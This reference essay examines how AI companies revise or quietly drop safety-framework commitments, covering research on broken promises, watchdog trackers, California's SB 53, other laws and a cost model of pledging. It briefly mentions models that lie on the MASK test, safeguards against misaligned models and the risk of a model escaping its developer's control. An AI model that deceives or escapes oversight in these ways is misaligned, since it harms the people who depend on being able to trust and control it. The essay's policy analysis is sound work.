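The finding about unrelated admissions also applies to how a company words its announcement. Anthropic's February 2026 post admitted other shortcomings but did not use the word "pause". On Jordan's account, Kaplan's blunter interview with Time should therefore have reduced resentment more, even though it produced the harsher headline.

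If people resent unearned credit, an exposed company should suffer more when its reputation is good, and the evidence mostly supports this. In Lewin and Warren's final experiment, conflicting information did more damage to a company with high credibility than to one with low credibility, although people rated the less credible company lower to begin with. Eco-Business' *‘Boys will be boys’* reports, across two studies, that the market punished greenwashing much less when people already regarded the firm as dirty. Together with *Softening the Blow*, these findings suggest that a trusted company has more to lose if somebody exposes it and may gain little by confessing first.

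### Promises made on principle

Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt ran 15 studies on leaders who change their minds about moral questions. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one in which nearly 800 participants read about a member of Congress taking a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some read a moral justification ("it's a matter of justice") and others a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. Then the politician switched sides. Participants thought politicians who had first given a moral justification were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had given a practical one. Even participants who agreed with the new position thought so, though a little less strongly.

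The researchers found the same thing when they replaced the politicians with managers and business leaders, such as a manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system. Some of the 15 studies showed no significant effect, but the combined data from nearly 6,000 participants showed a modest effect that supported the main finding.

The reason for the change made some difference. Fradera reports that leaders who abandoned a moral position for practical reasons fared worse. When a politician changed sides after spending time with a death row inmate, participants still considered the change hypocritical but also more courageous. Adams writes in a University of Utah article on the research that blaming circumstances beyond the leader's control also helped, but less.

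AI safety frameworks contain both moral and practical promises. A promise not to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is close to a moral position, while a promise to repeat a test every few months is practical. Companies often present the whole document as an expression of their values, which probably makes routine technical revisions look worse than they are. Competition is a particularly weak excuse for dropping the moral promises. Citing it should help a little because it is beyond the company's control, but many readers will also see it as a practical reason for giving up a principle.

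Firm wording also makes a reversal look worse. Kellogg Insight's *Surprising Role of Surprise in Hypocrisy* describes research in which people who contradicted themselves surprised others more, and so seemed more hypocritical, when they had expressed more certainty about their original position. But hedging can also damage a speaker's reputation. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies, with 3,545 participants in total, in which people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and acted accordingly, faced a greater social penalty than people who took an absolute stand against lying and then lied.

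An escape clause is a hedge of this kind. If the finding also applies to companies, one that openly says it will relax its safeguards when its rivals do could lose more goodwill than one that promises never to relax them and later does. That would give companies a reason to make firm promises in public and put the exceptions in a footnote, which is roughly what Anthropic did in 2023. It would also make the effect of harsh coverage harder to predict, since a company that makes its promises more flexible to avoid accusations of betrayal may lose goodwill immediately.

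Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that studies of leaders who change their minds leave out the details people normally use to tell a genuine change from pandering. The objection is a good one, because a vignette of a few sentences can't convey a real company's history. A vignette about a company "revising its safety policy" would leave out, for instance, the training run that OpenAI halted in August 2026, the month it rewrote its policy.

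### Which reasons soften the penalty

Political scientists have studied broken public commitments mainly in the context of war. "Audience costs" are the loss of support at home that a leader suffers for threatening another country and then backing down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used survey experiments and found such costs under a wide range of conditions. The costs rose as the president escalated the threat. Asked why they disapproved, 72 percent of respondents cited the inconsistency between the president's words and actions.

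*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) extended the experiment to promises. Its 2,226 participants read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. The American president either threatened to send troops or promised to stay out, and then either kept to that position or reversed it. Some of those who read about a reversal also learned that new information had prompted it.

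The president lost support for both kinds of reversal, but lost more for threatening force and backing down than for promising to stay out and then going in. Much of the penalty came from people's concern about whether anyone would believe future American promises. New information reduced the penalty in both cases, as Levendusky and Horowitz had found in 2012 for broken threats. Respondents even rewarded a president who backed down from a threat because of new information, but such information helped less when the president had promised to stay out.

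The most important promises in safety frameworks resemble a president's promise to stay out of a war, because the company promises not to train or release a model under certain conditions and breaks its word by going ahead. Saying "we have learned more since we wrote this" may therefore protect an AI company less than it protects a president who backs away from a war. The public may have rewarded the president partly out of relief at avoiding war, and the release of a riskier model brings no similar relief. But the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out was also smaller to begin with, and an invasion and a software release are different enough that neither point should carry much weight.

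An excuse can work even when the audience distrusts the person who gives it. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) found that Donald Trump and Barack Obama could both reduce the penalty for backing down by saying that it was in America's interest, and that even Democrats accepted this from Trump. An AI company with a poor reputation may also benefit from giving a sound reason. But participants in these experiments read the leader's reason as the leader gave it, and an explanation can soften the penalty only if it reaches the audience more or less intact. News audiences often get a paraphrase. CNN, for example, made Anthropic's reasons sound more commercial than the company's own wording had.

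### Whether extra disclosure can make up for a broken promise

Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley found that people mind a great deal when someone breaks a promise, but give little extra credit to someone who exceeds one. This gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic's new Risk Reports will offset any of the anger over its dropped promise to pause.

Chicago Booth's *Don't Bother Doing More Than You Promised* describes an experiment in which 60 students earned money for each puzzle they solved, up to 40. They didn't have time to finish, so each had a partner who promised to solve ten. The researchers secretly had some partners solve ten, some five and some fifteen. Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* gives happiness ratings from the same research on a scale from −5 to 5. People rated a broken promise at about −3, a kept promise at 4 and an exceeded promise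 at 3. Looking back later, they rated the broken promise at −2 and the exceeded one at 3.5, so their anger at the first and lack of gratitude for the second both faded somewhat.

Solving five extra puzzles is more of what the partner promised, whereas a Risk Report is different from a pause. Someone who cared about the promise mainly because it made Anthropic think hard about danger might accept the reports as a fair exchange, but someone who wanted the company to pause would not. Still, the asymmetry in these ratings makes it unlikely that a company can make up for breaking a promise in one area by doing more than it promised in another.

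### From survey participants to investors, recruits and regulators

AI companies depend on investors, scarce technical staff, large business customers and governments, not on the people who usually take part in these experiments. Lewin and Warren made some attempt to cover the first two groups. In an experiment with 107 adults, most of them in Britain, they showed everyone a positive report from a company called Nova and gave about half of them contradictory figures, supposedly published by Forbes. They then asked participants about buying from Nova, working there, and what share of an imaginary retirement fund they would invest in it. Across their experiments, people who saw a company as hypocritical were less interested in all three.

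Respondents had nothing at stake when they answered a question about an imaginary pension, so their answers may show only their attitudes. As with news framing, attitudes may shift much more than behaviour. Opinion surveys have the same problem. In September 2026 the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, which encourages companies to act on climate change, warned in *Consumer Attitudes on Corporate Climate Action* that companies seen as backing down risk losing sales as well as credibility, but what people tell pollsters about their shopping is weak evidence of what they buy.

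Experiments also guarantee that participants read the relevant information. *Climate Pledges and Greenwashing*, which included an eye-tracking study with 500 people, tested whether consumers notice, understand and act on what firms disclose about their net-zero and carbon-neutral pledges. It concluded, according to its subtitle, that providing information does not work. If ordinary customers ignore explanations of climate pledges, few will study the change log of a safety framework.

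Recruits are a better match for the experiments in one respect. Lewin and Warren note that job seekers can't learn much about an employer early on, so they rely on its reputation. But a machine-learning researcher choosing between AI companies often has friends at several of them and can ask what happened. The vignettes also present one company at a time, but several leading companies have weakened their promises to pause, so a recruit who disapproves has few other leading companies to choose from. A company may lose trust without losing staff if its rivals have lost as much trust.

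Expert audiences may rely less on headlines but be no more forgiving. Tomz found the largest audience costs among politically active people, who presumably knew more about foreign policy than most. Specialists who read safety frameworks closely might also be the hardest to satisfy, although Williams and Freund viewed Anthropic's revision more favourably the longer they studied it.

Regulators differ most from the people in the experiments. They can demand documents, so they don't have to infer a company's honesty from its press releases. Unlike a voter in a survey, they can also impose fines, and they can treat an admission as evidence in an enforcement case as well as a sign of good faith. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that disclose their own violations, describes how governments encourage organisations to report their misdeeds, while organisations hesitate because they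 fear the legal and social consequences. For a company under investigation, legal advice to stay quiet may easily outweigh a modest gain in public trust.

Some evidence on investors from real markets is less favourable to openness than the laboratory results. Trellis, which covers corporate sustainability, reported on research into missed emissions targets. After press articles about two firms that had missed theirs, both firms' share prices fell relative to the market, and both later faced shareholder proposals on the environment. Two firms are too few to support a general conclusion, but Trellis also described a tendency to penalise more transparent companies. This is consistent with the experiments, because they compare a company that confesses with one that has already been caught, while in real markets a company that keeps quiet about a missed target may never be caught.

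## Who notices unannounced changes, and which laws require notice

A company that quietly drops a commitment avoids bad press only if nobody finds out. For AI safety frameworks, the chance of discovery has depended mostly on a few people who read long policy documents closely and remember what the last version promised. Since January 2026, it has also depended on California law, which requires the largest developers to publish and justify important changes to their frameworks.

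### Comparing the old text with the new

The simplest way to find a dropped promise is to compare two versions of the policy. A company's own summary of the differences is less reliable because it can leave changes out. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it attached a log of twelve "key changes", including some unflattering ones, such as a decision to "deprioritize safety drills". But in both the log and its blog post, OpenAI omitted the change to fine-tuned models that Steven Adler objected to.

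In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of a model fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, which help show how much a determined attacker could get out of the model. The 2025 framework mentions fine-tuning a model for testing only as an example of what OpenAI might do if it plans to release the weights. A footnote adds that a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly. Someone who read only the new framework would not learn that OpenAI had once promised more.

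The log also left out a change to outside checks. In 2023, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results. It now brings in outside evaluators only when it decides that a deployment warrants them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new wording weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the audit promise. It also said that OpenAI had ignored the promise about fine-tuned versions. If that is right, deleting the two promises is less alarming than it would be if OpenAI had been keeping them.

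Comparing texts shows only changes in wording, so it cannot settle whether a company keeps its promises. A company that ignores a promise but leaves it on the page will look consistent, while one that deletes it will seem to have retreated. The method also requires a copy of the old text, which can be hard to find when a company overwrites a web page instead of issuing a numbered document.

### What the trackers catch

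Some groups use software to compare versions of documents. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. It tracks the rules these services set for using their products, so its collection may not include safety frameworks.

Tracking software detects trivial edits as readily as important ones, so a person still has to decide which edits matter. In September 2026, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) recorded that OpenAI had removed links to several technical reports and system cards (the safety reports that accompany a model) from a safety page. OpenAI could have been hiding test results, or the links may simply have moved behind a "Load more" button that it had also added to the list. The tracker rated the change as low in severity.

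The Midas Project, a watchdog group, publishes such judgments on a public dashboard called Watchtower. The dashboard records changes to companies' AI safety policies and cases where a company seems to have broken a policy without changing it. Brittney Gallagher describes several of these cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The clearest case involves xAI, the company that makes Grok. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Anyone could check this case because xAI had published a numerical limit and the model had a score on the same test.

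The group had a harder time with Google. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run additional ones. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, Gallagher inferred, plausibly, that the updated mode had been running on the new model all along, but only Google could confirm this.

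Trackers can also be too confident about what a policy means. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classed it as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that triggers safeguards against misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend). OpenAI said its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously for long periods. According to Gallagher, Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. A tracker that records the case as evasion may be right about OpenAI's motive, but the critic who compared OpenAI's two frameworks in April 2025 had already noted that the text was unclear and that the safeguards might depend on long-range autonomy.

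### What former employees add

Former employees know which rules mattered inside the company and which staff ignored. Adler complained about fine-tuned models within about a day of OpenAI publishing its new framework, although the company had not listed the change. An outsider would have had to compare two long documents to find it, and might not have seen why it mattered.

However, former staff can't observe what the company does after they leave, so their knowledge goes out of date. Current employees are better placed to notice changes. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets them request a summary of a model's test results and report suspected violations internally. But they have far more to lose than former staff by talking to a reporter.

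People inside a company can also describe pressures that don't appear in any document. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. A company that gave in to it would have broken its policy without changing the text, and no tracker would have detected it. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, was explaining why Anthropic had abandoned the rule, so his account helped people understand the old policy only when it was too late to act on it.

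### Two discoveries about Anthropic in May 2025

Unlike a tracker's software, journalists can ask the company for an explanation and publish the answer. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company had not kept its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. After he published, Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely included that response but noted that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and that these were still missing.

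He also had to clarify his claim that Anthropic had made the change without saying so. The main version history on the company's website did not mention the dropped promise, but it linked to a PDF comparing the two versions, which did. The record is still confusing, because the spokesperson pointed to October 2024, while Anthropic's later change log lists the commitment as ending in March 2025.

That same month Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noticed that Anthropic had narrowed its security requirements about a week before it switched on its ASL-3 protections. Its security no longer had to prevent theft of the model weights by employees who already had some access to the systems that process them. Anthropic called this a minor change and gave its reasons. Greenblatt suspected that the change could affect a large share of technical staff, and he worried that the company might have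 been out of compliance before making it. He acknowledged that Anthropic might have complied throughout and that outsiders had no way to tell.

Greenblatt credited Anthropic with making the change easy to see, since it publishes a comparison with each new version. Such comparisons give critics most of the evidence they need. If critics then accuse a company of acting "quietly", its managers may see less reason to publish comparisons. Criticism of the timing is fairer, because when a company weakens a rule days before it takes effect, outsiders have no time to object, however clearly the company labels the change.

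Detecting unannounced changes also takes effort, and nobody is required to do it. Greenblatt said that this sort of criticism took so much time that he had left other concerns about AI companies unpublished. Experts may therefore notice some dropped commitments that the public never hears about.

### How much of this reached the general press

On 4 February 2025, Google rewrote its AI principles and removed a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. This dropped promise attracted the most attention that year, and readers could grasp it immediately. Google's blog post explaining the new principles discussed global competition over AI but did not mention the weapons pledge. Major newspapers and broadcasters in several countries reported the deletion anyway. Many reporters already knew about the pledge because Google had made it after its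 own staff protested against a Pentagon drone project.

A month later the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed a page about the 2023 White House commitments from its website. TechCrunch reported the removal, and coverage stayed mostly within the technology press. Anthropic responded that it still stood by the commitments and would make this clearer on its site. If that was accurate, it had removed the page without dropping the commitments.

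OpenAI's April rewrite received general business coverage, but little of it concerned the unlisted change. Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article led with the change on persuasion, which OpenAI had announced, and gave one paragraph to Adler's point about fine-tuned models. Anthropic's May changes seem to have attracted even less general attention. Time published a story the same day about Claude Opus 4 triggering ASL-3 protections, so its readers learned that Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. Lovely's and Greenblatt's findings circulated mainly in a newsletter, on social media and on specialist forums.

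In these four cases, press coverage seems to have depended more on how easily a reporter could state the change than on how much it mattered for safety. "Google drops its pledge on AI weapons" needs no explanation, whereas Greenblatt's finding takes a paragraph to explain. A company that expects specialists to notice a change may still expect most of its customers never to hear about it. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, though, and they include only dropped commitments that somebody noticed.

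### Scoring companies on what they publish

Researchers can also check each company against a list of promises. Wang and colleagues did this for the eight White House commitments, scoring 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording. Two of the researchers separately made all 480 decisions and agreed on 75.6 percent of them. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording and resolved it by discussion. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports.

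OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83 percent, Google scored 80, and Apple came last with 13, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on it. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, partly because companies that made no image or audio models got the points automatically. The seven that did make them averaged 84 percent.

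An audit like this covers promises that no journalist would check one by one, and its ranking is easy to report. But it describes a single date, so it can reveal a quiet drop only if somebody repeats it. The researchers also scored evidence of action, not whether a company still displayed the pledge. Anthropic removed its White House page about two months after the cut-off. A later audit using the same method might have given the company the same score, because taking down a list of promises doesn't remove the evidence that a company has kept them.

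### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules cover large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

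Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, a developer that makes "a material modification" to its framework must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the modified framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The developer must also review its framework at least once a year.

SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework but requires it to do so publicly and give a reason, which should turn some quiet drops into open revisions. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, said the law ensures that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable".

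The law's 30-day window lets a company change a rule, release a model under the new one and explain the change afterwards. The law doesn't require the company to publish a comparison with the old text, so outsiders have to make their own. It also doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so the company initially decides which changes need a justification. A company can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

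SB 53 also covers only promises about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Under this law, Google could still delete its weapons pledge without notice, and a company could do the same with its White House commitments on privacy or labelling images.

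SB 53 might not have changed much even in the 2025 cases it covers in principle. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their revised frameworks and gave reasons for the changes. To challenge OpenAI's change to how its framework treats fine-tuned models, a prosecutor would have had to argue that the change was material by itself and that the company's general reasons did not justify it. The law should make more difference when a company rewrites its framework and says nothing.

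The California law's larger effect may be on companies that leave their frameworks unchanged but don't follow them. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which she reported was worth $730 billion. The fine is trivial for a company that size, but journalists could report a court finding that a company had broken its own safety rules much more easily than a watchdog's interpretation of those rules.

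### New York, Illinois, Europe and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains much the same duty. Large developers that make material changes to their framework must republish it with a justification, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written while the final amendment was pending, gave the deadline as 30 days. It quoted a lawyer who expected companies to redact these frameworks more heavily than their other reports. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

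Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could catch a company ignoring a promise that remains in its published text, which outsiders can rarely do. The law also has the same 30-day rule, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the same maximum penalties as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins. The framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

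Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Under the version that the European Commission published in July 2025, signatories agree to attach a change log to every update of their safety framework, explaining how and why they changed it. They must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days. This notice is faster and more detailed than the American rules require, but it goes to a regulator rather than the public. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so European officials could know about a weakened commitment that journalists don't.

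The White House has set the newest deadline. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so they will have to choose auditors before knowing the standards. The accord is voluntary, so a company could drop this commitment too.

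### Anthropic's separate document for the law

A law that makes companies follow their published frameworks also gives them a reason to commit to less in those frameworks. Critics think Anthropic has already responded this way. When the company endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise what it and others already did, and gave its RSP as the example. Anthropic (2025) also listed as one of the bill's achievements that companies would have to be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties".

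When the law was about to take effect, however, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, instead of using the RSP to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) treated the framework simply as a compliance plan and described Anthropic as the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. Gallagher thought the company was moving its promises out of the law's reach. She describes the framework as significantly thinner than the RSP and says it defines levels of risk without tying any binding protections to them. This left Anthropic's detailed promises in the RSP, which was not legally binding, while the legally binding framework promised little. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from the RSP.

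Anthropic says the two documents serve different purposes. The compliance framework is for SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". This distinction is reasonable, because a company that had to defend every sentence of its most ambitious policy to a prosecutor would probably write a less ambitious one. A voluntary policy lets it continue to make promises it isn't sure it can keep. Some Canadian oil companies faced a similar choice and took down environmental claims when a 2024 law exposed them to penalties for unsupported ones.

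But the explanation supports much of the critics' point. Anthropic had praised the law for making companies answer for the commitments in their frameworks, then kept its most detailed commitments in a document it did not offer for that purpose. The two documents may be less separate legally than either side suggests, because SB 53 also forbids a developer from making false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore still be liable if it said it was following the RSP when it knew it wasn't, though that rule would not make it liable for openly changing its commitments.

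Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53 is thinner than its RSP but, according to the company, covers nuclear and radiological threats, which Anthropic removed from the RSP in February 2026. SB 53 names those weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk, so a company can't easily leave them out of its compliance framework. The law seems to have determined which dangers Anthropic must address but let the company decide how much to promise about each. This one case can't show that legal requirements generally lead companies to promise less, and Anthropic might have loosened the RSP for competitive reasons even without the law.

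### The case for leaving the content to companies

California's legislators chose not to dictate what companies must promise in their safety frameworks. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "light-touch approach" that set no particular standards for safety plans and only required companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason, contrasting it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in a failed California bill of the previous year. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. The company called its own 2023 risk levels speculative and replaced them within two years, and a statute that had copied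 them would have been much harder to correct.

Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies should either. Her model is American accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it, so that no company chooses the rules for its own audit. She also quotes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark for licensed private bodies that would compete to develop methods for meeting goals the government sets. No such body yet exists for AI.

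Without one, a company can make an audit easy to pass by promising very little. Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to comply with, so she expects that an auditor would probably pass the company. The same could happen in Illinois from 2028, even if auditors there can tell whether a company has kept its promises.

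## How a company chooses between keeping, revising, dropping and not promising

American lawmakers have mostly left AI companies to decide what their safety frameworks promise, so managers who expect harsh press can promise less before they publish a pledge. The law professors Goetz and Scott (1980) complained in *Enforcing Promises* that most earlier work on broken promises had examined how penalties affect promises people have already made, but had overlooked how penalties affect the number of promises people make and how firm those promises are.

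Goetz and Scott used the term "regret contingency" for an event that makes someone wish they had never promised. When one occurs, the person either keeps the promise at a loss or breaks it and accepts the penalty, whichever leaves them better off. Someone who foresees this can attach conditions to the promise, as an AI company does with an escape clause, or make fewer promises. Goetz and Scott expected people to do more of both as the penalty rose. They focused mainly on damages awarded by courts, but they also counted lost esteem and lost future business as penalties, and bad press can cause both.

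### Four options and their costs

A small model illustrates how these pressures could combine for an AI company. It was made for this reference, uses invented numbers and leaves out a good deal.

Suppose a company is considering an explicit pledge, such as a promise not to release any model above a certain level of danger. The pledge would bring a benefit, B, in customers, recruits and goodwill from governments. There is a probability, q, that it will later become costly, perhaps because the company has built a model close to the limit and a rival is about to release a similar one. The company would then have to choose between:

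- keeping the pledge, at a cost of K, mostly in lost sales and lost ground to rivals;
- revising it openly, at a cost of R, the reputational penalty for doing so;
- dropping it quietly, which costs nothing unless outsiders find out. They do so with probability p, and the company then pays a penalty of D, so the expected cost is p × D, or pD.

Once it has made a pledge, the company chooses whichever of keeping, revising or dropping it costs least. Before pledging, it therefore expects the pledge to cost q times the smallest of K, R and pD. Not pledging brings no benefit and no cost, so the company pledges only if B is larger than that expected cost.

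Openly revising a pledge harms a company less than quietly dropping it when R, the harm from an announced revision, is less than pD, the chance of discovery times the harm if discovered. This is true when p is greater than R/D. Keeping the pledge is the best of the three when K, the burden of keeping it, is less than both R and pD. If the press punishes an announced change as severely as a hidden one, R equals D, and open revision can never harm the company less than a quiet drop, however likely discovery is. The experiments on companies that disclose their own bad news suggest that D is usually larger than R, though perhaps not by much for a company that people already trust.

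### The same company under mild and harsh coverage

Let B be 10, q be 0.5, K be 50 and D be 30. The table shows what the company does when coverage of open revisions gets harsher (R rises from 12 to 25), when discovery becomes more likely (p rises from 0.5 to 0.9), and finally when the pledge is easier to keep.

| Conditions | K | R | pD | What the company does | Net benefit of pledging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
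| Mild coverage, p = 0.5 | 50 | 12 | 15 | Pledges and, if the pledge becomes costly, revises it openly | 4 |
| Harsh coverage, p = 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 15 | Pledges and, if the pledge becomes costly, drops it quietly | 2.5 |
| Harsh coverage, p = 0.9 | 50 | 25 | 27 | Does not pledge | −2.5 |
| Harsh coverage, p = 0.9, cheaper pledge | 18 | 25 | 27 | Pledges and keeps the pledge | 1 |

With mild coverage, a pledge worth 10 carries an expected loss of 0.5 × 12, or 6, so the company gains by making it. Harsher coverage makes an open revision more damaging than a quiet drop, so the public hears less about the change. Better detection then rules out the quiet drop, but the company doesn't return to open revision. Its least damaging way out now carries a loss of 25, which makes the expected loss 12.5, so the company does better not to make the pledge.

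Better detection doesn't do this damage when coverage is mild. If R stays at 12 and p rises to 0.9, the company still pledges, revises openly and has a net gain of 4. The effect of a disclosure law like California's, which makes quiet drops harder to hide, could therefore depend on how reporters treat the changes companies announce.

The pledge that is easier to keep provides the strongest argument for harsh coverage. A company that would lose 18 by keeping its promise would still revise it under mild coverage, because it would lose only 12 by revising. Under harsh coverage it keeps the promise, and its own net benefit falls from 4 to 1. A promise to publish test results on schedule may be of this kind, but a promise to stop building more powerful models probably isn't. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's main argument for its 2026 revision was that it would fall behind if it slowed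 down alone. In this model, that means arguing that K, the loss from keeping the promise, had become very large.

So far the company has had to choose between an explicit pledge and no pledge. According to *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026), classical theories of corporate disclosure similarly assumed that firms either disclose fully or stay silent, while more recent theories let managers use vague language. Suppose the company can also make a vague pledge worth 3 at no risk. The vague pledge is worth more than an explicit one in all three harsh-coverage cases, including the one where the company would have kept its word. The company still promises something outsiders can check only under mild coverage, where an explicit pledge is worth 4.

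Companies do make their pledges vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that the August 2025 version added discretionary language in several places. Such changes may reflect what a company has learned, and the comparison doesn't link them to press coverage. Holden Karnofsky comes closer to describing the model's mechanism. He wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had viewed later changes as some critics do.

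### Numbers that reverse the result

The best choice changes with the values used. At the harshest values in the table, with K at 50, an explicit pledge is still worth more than a vague one if q is below 0.28. A company that thinks trouble is unlikely will therefore make firm promises even if it expects a hostile press. That may describe some AI companies in 2023, when their models were far from the thresholds they were writing. The explicit pledge is also the better choice if B is 20 instead of 10, because its net value rises to 7.5. And if readers see through vague language, so that a vague pledge is worth only 0.5, a company that can keep its promise for 18 goes back to making an explicit one.

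Harsh coverage might also raise the penalty for being caught. If R and D both double from their mild values, to 24 and 60, a quiet drop carries an expected loss of 30 when the chance of discovery is 50%, so the company would rather revise openly. But it would then expect to lose 12 on a pledge worth 10, so it doesn't pledge. If K is 18, it pledges and keeps its word. Coverage that is equally harsh on announced and hidden changes therefore pushes companies towards keeping their promises or not making them, rather than towards hiding changes.

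The press also has reason not to go as easy as possible on companies that revise their pledges. If revising carried no penalty, a company would do it whenever that was convenient, and once readers realised this they would stop rewarding pledges, so B would fall too. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, reached a similar conclusion about escape clauses in trade agreements, which let a government suspend its concessions without breaking the agreement. If the penalty for using the clause is too small, governments use it all the time and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too large, they abandon the agreement when domestic pressure becomes severe. The best penalty is therefore somewhere in between. Under the main world trade agreement, a government using the clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face equivalent retaliation.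 Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach.

The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. Governments tolerate each other's use of an escape clause partly because they may want to use it themselves one day, and newspapers don't have that reason to be lenient. A trade agreement also specifies in advance the consequences of using the clause, while an AI company has to guess how the press will respond. If managers expect worse coverage than they would get, they will unnecessarily promise less.

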